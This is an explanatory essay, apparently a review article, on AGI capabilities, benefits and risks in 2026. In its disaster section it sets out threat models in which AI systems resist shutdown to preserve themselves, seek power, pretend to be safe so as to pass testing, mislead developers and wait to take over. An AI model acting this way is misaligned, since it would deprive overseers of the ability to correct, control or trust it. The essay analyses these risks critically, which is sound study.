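The reverse has happened in 2026. Two capability indices show no jump to match the one in pretraining loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a METR research note. The sevenfold figure therefore does not mean that AI is becoming more capable seven times as fast. METR tentatively suggests that the mismatch arises because models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers.

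### Famous open problems

The clearest evidence of what these methods can do comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Harvard and Anthropic, announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. Prime numbers, such as 7 and 13, become rarer as one counts upwards, and a simple formula estimates how many there are below any given number. The hypothesis tightly limits how far that estimate can be from the true count.

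The proof is correct. Alpöge released it as code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that, the day after the announcement, the Lean community certified both the statement and the proof as correct. Several independent checking programs accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been proved never to accept a false proof.

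Not long before, Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published by Anthropic on 10 August, describes asking an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude raised the share of these zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%, but Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof. Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, published two days later, was quite accurate about the significance of the result, though its headline was out of date by the end of November.

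Dupré (2026) recalls in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that another success, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, had come in September and led to a dispute about credit. Retrieving stored answers cannot explain these proofs or Astra's result on prime numbers.

It is harder to say how much of the Riemann proof was Claude's. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge began with an easier version of the problem, then steered the search towards a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion late on, and Alpöge wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore very strong evidence that AI can contribute original mathematics of the highest difficulty, but weaker evidence that Claude could have done it alone.

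Mathematics also suits these methods unusually well. Proofs can be checked automatically and without error, so a model can make a huge number of attempts and learn from each. Few other kinds of work allow this. Inferring general intelligence from success in mathematics resembles the reasoning of early researchers who took chess for the core of human thought, and so generalized from one impressive skill to all the others. The inference is better supported now, because the same kind of model also writes programs and plays unfamiliar games, but it is still uncertain. Before the proof, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland had said that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet", but he called the proof a human triumph when it came.

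Several predictions that AI would hit a ceiling have nevertheless failed. In March 2022 Gary Marcus argued in an essay that deep learning, the family of methods behind language models, was hitting a wall. In late 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. He was right about pretraining at the time, according to OpenAI's own figures, but AI progress did not stall. Reinforcement learning kept it going, and then the gains from pretraining recovered. The idea that language models can only rearrange what they have read has also become very hard to defend.

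These failures do not quite vindicate scaling on its own, because developers got past the plateau partly by adding a new kind of training. Marcus has long recommended combining neural networks with programs that follow explicit logical rules, and a language model working with a proof checker is such a combination. "Present methods" also keep changing, so a sceptic may be right that a given year's methods would never have led to AGI and still be surprised by what later methods can do.

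### The gaps that remain

Sceptics mostly name five things that people can do but current systems cannot do well enough, or at all. Evidence from 2026 shows that some of these gaps have narrowed much more than others.

One gap is learning after training. Training adjusts a model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and developers normally freeze them before release. A new employee gets better at the job every week, but a frozen model has to rely on notes from earlier work. Astra's results on unfamiliar games show that it can learn from experience within a session, and its notes carry some of that over to later sessions. Notes are a good way to remember that a client wants invoices on Fridays, but a less promising way to acquire a skill, just as reading a book about swimming is a poor way to learn to swim. It is still unclear whether notes are enough for a job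 that takes months to learn.

Sceptics also complain that models need far too much data. A person hears and reads perhaps a few hundred million words by adulthood, while *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) refers to hundreds of trillions of *tokens*, or pieces of words, which is about a million times as much. The difference is so large that it probably reflects a weakness in how models learn, although the comparison is a little unfair, because evolution had already prepared the brain, whereas pretraining starts from nothing.

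To get some idea of where progress has come from, Patel and Han took a public recipe for building models and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. With better data, a model needed a twelfth of the computing to reach the same score. With better recipes, it needed a little over a quarter. Developers have therefore gained more from finding better text than from making models learn more from the same text. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, and that the main value of better recipes may have been to make large models trainable at all. They also don't know whether text written by AI can replace human text when that runs out. If it can't, data efficiency will limit how far models can improve, as well as how expensive they are to train.

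Reliability over long tasks has improved the most. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *METR Time Horizons* reports that for recent models the horizon has doubled about every three and a half months, or grown about tenfold a year. METR's original estimate was a doubling every seven months, or about threefold growth a year.

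Succeeding half the time is a low standard, however. Suppose that a model has a horizon of ten hours and is equally likely to fail at any point in its work. It would then succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about three hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes. An employer who can't easily check the work will care most about the last figure. Even so, if the horizon grew tenfold each year, those nine minutes would become fifteen hours in two years. METR's tests may not be able to follow the trend for that long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities they track are also getting harder to measure.

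Success with proofs, programs and games on a screen is no evidence either way about whether machines can master physical skills. Dreyfus's point about the body applies here. People have written down much of what they know about mathematics, but hardly anything about how it feels to fold a shirt or tighten a screw without stripping it, so a model has almost no text to learn from. Robots also have to practise in real time and can break things, unless a simulation is realistic enough to replace the practice. This gap doesn't matter under definitions of AGI that leave out physical tasks, but it could delay AGI by many years if the standard is most paid work.

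The last gap is open-ended work, where nobody can say in advance what a good result would be. Reinforcement learning needs a way to score each attempt, which is easy for a proof but hard for a business strategy or a decision about which question to study. Astra more than doubled its predecessor's score on AutomationBench but still scored below 50%. The benchmark probably understates the difficulty of open-ended work, because it has a scoring rule.

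Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is roughly 17 million lines long and came without a paper to explain it. A computer could check the proof, but mathematicians still had to find out why the hypothesis is true. Claude had failed in August, and by November Alpöge was choosing the direction of the search, so the success does not show how good Claude's own judgement would have been. A better test would be to let a model choose its own problems for a year, then ask experts whether they had been worth solving, without telling them which problems were the model's.

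## The case that AGI would be a great good

People care whether AGI can be built mainly because of what they think it would do for them or to them. The optimists expect it to deliver most of what people have long hoped for from science, and to do so within a few years. Their argument has four premises:

1. The worst human problems, such as disease and poverty, persist largely because people have not applied enough intelligence to them.
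2. AGI would supply intelligence cheaply and in huge quantities.
3. The benefits would reach most people.
4. The systems would stay under human control.

The argument still works with a weaker first premise, that more intelligence would help a great deal even if other things are also in short supply.

### What the optimists predict

The most famous predictions come from Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. According to Fortune (2026), he predicted that AI would reach human-level intelligence around 2029 and that people and computers would essentially merge around 2045. The 2029 date seemed eccentric in 2005 but no longer does. The merger would require people to agree to it, as well as progress in AI.

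Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post from June 2025, argues that ideas and the energy to carry them out have been the basic limits on human progress. He predicts that both will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He expected AI to produce new insights in 2026, which it did, at least in mathematics. He also expected robots to do tasks in the real world in 2027. More loosely, he suggests that by 2035 people might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next. All this depends on someone solving the alignment problem, the first step in his plan. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, accuses him of making a good outcome sound like the default.

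Altman expects robots to build data centres and more robots, until intelligence costs little more than the electricity it uses. He puts the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, one dollar pays for the electricity of nearly 20,000 queries. An agent that works on one problem for days uses far more electricity, but it could still be cheap compared with a scientist's salary.

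Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, talks of "radical abundance". In a 2025 interview with *Wired*, he described AGI as a way to solve the problems that many others depend on. With cheap clean energy, for example, a dry country could desalinate seawater and would have less reason to fight its neighbours over a river.

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* gives the most detailed forecast. It covers the five to ten years after the arrival of powerful AI, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He predicts that biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress in that time. People could then prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's disease, cure most mental illness and live to about 150.

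Amodei expects such speed because he thinks a large supply of gifted researchers could make major discoveries at least ten times as often. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it for general gene editing. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so different teams could pursue them at once.

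CRISPR is a good example, because what was missing for much of that time does seem to have been an idea. But other discoveries had to wait for new instruments, and researchers who succeed repeatedly may owe some of their success to better-funded laboratories.

Some of the forecasts are weaker. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and thinks a reduction of 95% or more is possible. At 2% a year, a 95% reduction would take almost 150 years. He also argues that doubling the human lifespan would continue a trend, since life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century. Much of that rise came from preventing child deaths, a gain that can't be repeated. Amodei acknowledges that slowing ageing is a different task. He adds that people might double the lifespan without knowing it, because nobody would yet have lived that long.

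### The bottleneck objection

The usual objection to the first premise is that progress needs much more than intelligence. A new drug also needs experiments, clinical trials, a regulator's approval and a factory, and even a brilliant researcher testing a drug for aging in mice has to wait for the mice to age.

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, and researchers spend three of those years designing molecules and analysing results. If AI made this stage ten times as fast, it would take 0.3 years, while the rest would still take seven. The whole project would then take 7.3 years, only 27% less than before. Even if the stage took no time at all, the saving would be 30%.

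In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes

1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. In the example the result is 1/0.73, or about 1.4. To make a project ten times as fast, AI would have to speed up more than 90% of it.

Amodei anticipated this objection. An air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots, and he thinks people should ask in the same way how much more intelligence would help with a given task. He lists five things that limit its usefulness:

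| Limiting factor | Example | How intelligence might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at a fixed pace | Learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals |
| Lack of data | Physicists have too little accelerator data to choose between theories | Build a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | A chaotic system is unpredictable beyond a short time | Hardly at all |
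| Constraints from people | Legal requirements, habits, governments | Improve the system of clinical trials |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Not at all |

He expects these factors to hold AI back a lot at first and less as time goes on.

The drug example is also about how long one project takes, whereas Amodei's forecast is about how much a whole field achieves. A field that runs ten times as many projects at once can make ten times as many discoveries a year, even if each takes nearly as long as before. This is why he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one.

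Running more projects requires more laboratories and more patients. Where these are scarce, intelligence can still help people choose what to test. If one in ten of the ideas a laboratory tests is right, and better judgement raises that to one in five, the same laboratory makes twice as many discoveries.

Clinical trials are a harder case. Amodei blames bureaucracy for some of the delay, but thinks much of it is because most new drugs barely work. A small benefit is hard to tell from chance, so a trial needs many patients. The number needed is roughly proportional to one over the square of the benefit, so a trial of a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, partly because the vaccines worked so well.

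A smaller trial can still take a long time, however. If a drug is meant to prevent dementia in people who are now 50, researchers may have to wait decades for the result, unless they find an early sign that reliably predicts who will become ill. Amodei guesses that such reliable signs may be the most important thing still missing for drugs against ageing.

*Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) objects to Amodei's forecast on the grounds of human imperfections and existing institutional and legal constraints. Measles shows how serious these obstacles can be. Doctors have had a cheap, effective vaccine since the 1960s, yet the disease still kills around 100,000 people a year, most of them young children. The first premise is much more plausible for Alzheimer's, which not even the richest and best-run country knows how to prevent. Amodei accepts a version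 of this point, and is less confident that AI can end poverty than that it can invent new treatments.

### What scientists report

Scientists already use AI heavily, so there is some evidence about where the bottlenecks are. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*).

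Checking the AI's work uses up some of the time saved. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Checking takes more work in biology than in mathematics, because somebody has to make a newly designed protein and test it in a living system. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, said that automated laboratories can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

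These results fit the bottleneck objection, but the scientists came from online panels, which may include too many frequent users of AI, and they estimated their own savings. They were also describing tools that help with parts of their work, whereas Amodei's forecast is about systems that do almost everything a biologist does, including directing the experiments.

A growing backlog of untested ideas may even be useful. A laboratory that can test ten ideas will probably do better choosing them from a thousand than from twenty, but only if someone can tell which are promising. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), the most urgent question for science funders and policymakers is how to validate AI-generated ideas.

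Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) models what would happen if AI took over more of the work. According to the Korean summary *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), research output in statistics and computer science roughly doubles with current AI. If AI did every step that is not physical, output would rise by up to 15 or 16 times. These are scenarios based on assumptions, not forecasts. By Amdahl's law, a sixteenfold gain is possible only if no more than about 6% of the work continues at its old speed. That is believable for statistics but not for medicine, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that laboratory work limits progress in biology and chemistry. Most of Amodei's cures therefore depend on fields that are likely to speed up less.

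*Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), found that 98% of the scientists surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The respondents had signed up for a ChatGPT plan, so the figure is not very informative. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all sell AI, so their evidence of bottlenecks is more persuasive than their evidence of gains.

### Whether the benefits would reach people

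The third premise covers both access to what AGI produces and an income to live on. Access is the easier part. Amodei guesses that about half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. Vaccination campaigns have eradicated smallpox, and better inventions can make such campaigns simpler. A malaria vaccine that people need only once is easier to deliver than treatment for every new infection. Mobile phones also spread quickly through sub-Saharan Africa without help from charities, though people are more eager to get phones than measles vaccine.

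Amodei is more tentative about incomes in poor countries. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year, which he thinks would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. At that rate, his starting figure of about $2,000 a person would grow to about $12,400 in ten years, close to China's level, but only to about $5,000 in five. The East Asian economies he cites as a precedent grew by about 10% a year.

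In rich countries the main worry is wages. Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but trusts people to find new things to do, as they did after the industrial revolution. He adds that people care about other people and not very much about machines. Chess fans still follow human champions even though a phone could beat them, which gives his view some support, though very few people make a living from chess.

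Economists have a more general reason for hope, called *comparative advantage*. Suppose that in one hour an AI system can write 1,000 reports or plan 100 menus, while a person can write one report or plan half a menu. The AI could write ten reports in the time it needs to plan one menu, while the person could write only two in the time they need to plan one. Both sides therefore gain if the person plans menus and exchanges them for reports, even though the AI is far better at both tasks.

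This means people will always have something to sell, but not necessarily at a good price. The AI could plan half a menu, which takes the person an hour, in 18 seconds. If an hour of the AI's time costs $2, nobody has a reason to pay the person more than one cent for that hour's work. If computing is so scarce that an hour of the AI's time costs $2,000, the person can earn up to $10. The second and third premises are in tension because the cheaper AGI becomes, the more good it can do and the less people can earn by doing the same work.

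In 2024 Amodei thought that comparative advantage would protect workers for a while, perhaps even a little beyond the arrival of powerful AI. He is much less reassuring in his second long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026. He warns that if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, even tiny costs of dealing with them could make trade with them not worthwhile. He repeats his prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. When machines took over farm work, people moved to factories, but Amodei would bet "pretty strongly" against a similar recovery this time, because a machine with most human mental abilities could do the new jobs too.

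In the second essay, Amodei also says that some of the advances he hoped for in the first could be dangerous. Rapid progress in biology might let people increase human intelligence, for example, but the same changes could make people less stable or hungrier for power. He still believes a far better world is possible if people deal with the risks.

The worry about wages partly conflicts with the bottleneck objection. As long as people do the part of a job that machines can't, that part limits progress, but it can also pay well. In Amodei's example, AI does 90% of a job and the worker becomes much more productive by concentrating on the remaining 10%. When AI can do the last 10% as well, the bottleneck disappears, and so does the worker's bargaining power. It is therefore hard to argue both that AI will achieve little in a job because it still needs people and that it will put those people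 out of work. However, some bottlenecks, such as the slow growth of cell cultures, delay research without protecting anyone's wages.

If machines do most of the work, most of the income goes to their owners. Amodei can imagine AI companies and their suppliers being worth about $30 trillion, with personal fortunes in the trillions. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of the American economy, or about $600 billion today, and Elon Musk had passed that figure by January 2026. Amodei fears that people with such fortunes would gain political power too. Governments have to listen to ordinary people partly because the economy needs their work, and it would no longer need it.

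The optimists' best reply is that there would be plenty to share. Suppose wages are 60% of a country's income and the economy then grows by 10% a year, the lower end of the range that Amodei thinks possible. After ten years it would be 2.6 times as large. The government could then pay every worker their old wage, even if none of them worked, with 23% of the country's income. Many rich countries already collect more than that in tax, although they spend it on other things. Amodei supports progressive taxation, possibly aimed at AI companies in particular, and warns billionaires that if they oppose a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thinks Amodei's essay is more valuable for its remedies than for its warnings.

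Altman puts more weight on access. Once alignment is solved, he wants superintelligence to be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any one company or country. Cheap access would help a patient who needs a diagnosis, but it would do less for an accountant who has lost her job, because her former clients would have the same AI and wouldn't need to hire her.

Taxes could replace people's lost income, but only if their government has something to tax. The United States could tax the AI companies based there. Most poor countries have no such companies, so their people would depend on foreign governments and donors for a share of the profits.

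## The case that AGI would be a disaster

The optimists' fourth premise is that AI systems would stay under human control. If it is false, new cures and cheap energy may do people little good, because people would no longer decide how to use them. The most influential argument that AGI would be a disaster is about this loss of control. It requires only that machines be very good at pursuing goals that conflict with ours, not that they become conscious or hate anyone.

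### Goals and the means to reach them

The argument starts from the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in 2012 and made it famous in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His best-known example is a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then much of the universe into them.

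Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that a machine clever enough to outwit people would not necessarily be wise enough to see that paperclips don't matter, though many people hope it would be. His example is a program whose goal is to lose at chess. As the program becomes more intelligent, it gets better at losing but doesn't discover that it ought to win.

The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. As Carlsmith notes, intelligence and good goals could still tend to go together in practice. Companies train language models on human writing and reward them for being helpful, so the models' goals are hardly a random draw from all possible goals. The thesis is a good reason not to rely on intelligence alone to make a machine benevolent, but it doesn't show that the machine will be dangerous.

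The danger comes from a second idea, *instrumental convergence*, which means that very different goals give a system reasons to take the same intermediate steps. Stephen Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off unless its designers took special precautions, because a robot that is off can't win games. Bostrom developed the idea further, arguing that whatever a system's final goal is, it will usually do better if it keeps running, prevents people from changing the goal, gains resources and improves its own abilities. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives the modest example of an AI that can clean a factory better if it amasses supplies. Similarly, someone who wants to found a hospital and someone who wants to win an election both start by raising money.

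The strength of these reasons depends on the goal. A system adding up one column of figures gains nothing from owning a power station, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) states the thesis only for open-ended goals. But many of the jobs people would most like to hand over, such as running a company, are open-ended. A system may also have a reason to seek power but not act on it, because it cares more about obeying the law or would probably fail.

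If a capable system has a bad goal, instrumental convergence makes the mistake harder to correct than an ordinary accident. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, turned these ideas into an argument that readers can check one premise at a time. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, business strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand fairly accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over people. They could still be bad at many other things, so they need not be AGI by the stricter definitions.

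The probabilities below are Carlsmith's 2021 estimates for what will happen by 2070. Each assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them is valid.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
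| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

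He doubted premise 2 mainly because collections of specialised tools might do most of the work without planning. That looks less likely now that companies sell agents that plan and act. His doubts about premise 3 have held up better. He thought that selecting strongly against power-seeking during training might do much to prevent it, and that ordinary testing would expose many of the remaining problems. A system could get through testing by pretending to be safer than it was, but only if it cared what happened after its release and nobody caught it. However, a company might use a system it had doubts about because its competitors were doing the same.

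Premise 5 depends on how well people respond to early disasters. A trillion dollars in damage is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and a disaster of that size would be far from the end of human control. Governments might respond by banning some systems, much as several countries cut back nuclear power after accidents. Carlsmith thinks this response could fail if AI improves too quickly for people to learn from their mistakes, or if safer systems are more expensive or less capable than risky ones.

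The total is very sensitive to premises 3 and 5. Raising both from 40% to 80% gives a total of about 21%, while lowering both to 20% gives 1.3%. Reasonable people could hold either pair of estimates.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Setting the first two premises at 100% and leaving the rest unchanged gives almost the same figure, 9.9%. Someone who accepts his other numbers and thinks AI companies are close to building such systems should therefore put the risk at about one in ten.

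Carlsmith warns that his numbers are unstable and that most of the people he discusses the subject with share his worries. The method may also be biased, because people are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so an argument with more steps tends to get a lower total. Ten premises at 90% each multiply to only 35%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of the danger, calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith answers that an argument with very few premises can hide how many separate things have to go wrong. The breakdown is probably more useful than the total, because a reader who finds 5% absurdly high or low can identify which premise is responsible.

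### Why Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that they expect every human being to die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods anything like today's. They therefore want governments to stop anyone from building one.

Their estimate differs from Carlsmith's partly because their claim begins with "if", so it assumes his first two premises. His probabilities for the other four multiply to 9.9%. To be nearly certain of their claim, one has to be nearly certain of each of those four. At 90% each, the product is only 66%, and at 99% each, it is 96%.

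Yudkowsky and Soares are so confident of the third premise because nobody writes a modern AI's goals into it. Developers adjust its weights until it behaves well in training, so it could end up with any goals that produce that behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food. People came to love sweetness, and later invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Similarly, a system trained to please people might end up pursuing something that went along with pleasing them in training but has little to do with it elsewhere.

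Researchers call this a failure of *inner alignment*, because the system doesn't acquire the goal its developers trained it for. Growiec and Prettner point out that choosing that goal, *outer alignment*, is difficult too. People can't state their values exactly, so they use proxies such as income per person or reported life satisfaction. A proxy tends to become a poor guide once somebody tries hard to raise it.

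Yudkowsky and Soares differ from Carlsmith on the fourth and fifth premises because they expect no disasters that developers could learn from. They think a superintelligence that wanted to take over would wait until it could win. Developers would have to get its alignment right on what they call the first critical try, since nobody would be able to make a second. On the sixth premise, they think almost none of the strange goals that training might produce would leave any room for people.

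The comparison with evolution shows that a training process can produce goals its "designer" wouldn't want, but not that this is nearly inevitable. Developers can at least try to look inside a system, notice unwanted goals and start again, as evolution couldn't with our love of sweetness. They can also practise, even if they get only one critical try. The first crewed landing on the Moon succeeded at the first attempt, after years of partial rehearsals. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that an AI might try to mislead its developers, a problem the astronauts didn't face, and that a system too weak to take over may be a poor rehearsal for one that can. These are good reasons to put the third premise well above 40%, but they seem too weak to justify 99%, because nobody knows how well the methods that work on today's models will carry over.

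### From AGI to superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about superintelligence, whereas AGI would be only about as capable as a person. A single AGI could no more conquer the world than a single person could, so anyone who fears AGI for their reasons must think that superintelligence would soon follow.

One reason to expect this is that computers don't share the brain's physical limits. Carlsmith cites Bostrom's figures that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor runs through about two billion cycles. A computer wouldn't necessarily think ten million times as fast, since one thought may take it far more steps. But a company could speed up a human-level system by buying better hardware, or run a million copies of it, and it can't do either with a human worker. Carlsmith's own argument doesn't require superintelligence, because many copies of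 a system that outperforms people at a few important tasks might be enough.

The other reason is I. J. Good's argument that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one. This is now called *recursive self-improvement*. Whether it leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly research gets harder.

Suppose that doubling AI's research ability takes 12 months, after which AI does research twice as fast. If the next doubling needs the same amount of work, it takes six months, the one after that takes three, and any number of doublings fits into two years. Physical limits would end this eventually, but perhaps not before the systems were far more capable than people. If each doubling needs twice as much work as the last, every doubling takes 12 months. If each needs three times as much, the next two take 18 and 27 months, and progress slows even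 though AI is doing all the research. I. J. Good assumed something like the first case without arguing for it.

AI companies have begun to publish evidence on how much research their systems can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how coding agents are speeding up the company's own work. The Rundown AI's summary, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), reports that between March and October the share of delegated tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents were much better at some kinds of work than others. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

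The mix of tasks changed, so part of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. Researchers also criticised the agents' judgement. They said that the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed had come from people, but that OpenAI's coding tool had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

The research group Epoch AI set a harder test. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new way of improving a language model after its pretraining. They compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Each model got 3,000 hours on specialised chips. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra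 and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the published method in training but still fell short of its results.

Both sets of findings can be right. A research project consists of many tasks, and later ones often depend on earlier ones. An agent that succeeds at 46% of tasks will complete five in a row only about 2% of the time, unless it or a person notices the failures and tries again. Epoch AI's test is better evidence about whether AI can replace researchers, though it covers only one problem and the first two models tested are no longer the newest. OpenAI's figures are better evidence about how much AI helps researchers who stay in charge. If that help were great enough, an intelligence explosion might not require AI to replace researchers entirely.

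METR tried to measure the overall effect at another company, Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times with other companies' models included.

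Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the work and was about to sell shares, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors might well like the idea that its products were improving themselves. METR's openness about the redactions counts in its favour, but the 80% figure is still hard to assess.

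Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from more computing and better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and computing grows no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and there are no extra chips for experiments, improving methods three times as fast takes nine times the labour, because three is the square root of nine. Cotra's rough estimate is about ten times, since the easiest discoveries have already been made. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

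If that speed-up keeps growing, Cotra's simplest projection leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's findings the same way and thinks such a rapid advance would probably kill everyone. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff.

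The same calculation partly supports Lambert. If it takes ten times the labour to double the pace, and still more to keep it there, then AI has to keep improving at research just to prevent a slowdown. Scarce chips limit progress much as slow experiments do in drug development. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but much of its evidence is about tasks with clear answers. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly criticises benchmarks for mostly testing narrow work that is easy to check. The evidence so far shows that AI speeds up AI research, possibly a great deal, but not whether each gain makes the next one come sooner.

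Some people inside AI companies are worried too. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called on them to slow down voluntarily.

### Disasters without a rebellion

AGI could also be disastrous if it did exactly what somebody told it to. A terrorist group that wanted to make a new disease would once have needed several skilled biologists willing to help. The "Pandemic AI" that Hendrycks and colleagues describe would remove that obstacle. Defenders would have AI too, but vaccinating a population takes much longer than infecting one. Growiec and Prettner exclude accidents and deliberate misuse from their analysis, and note that the total risk must therefore be higher than they calculate.

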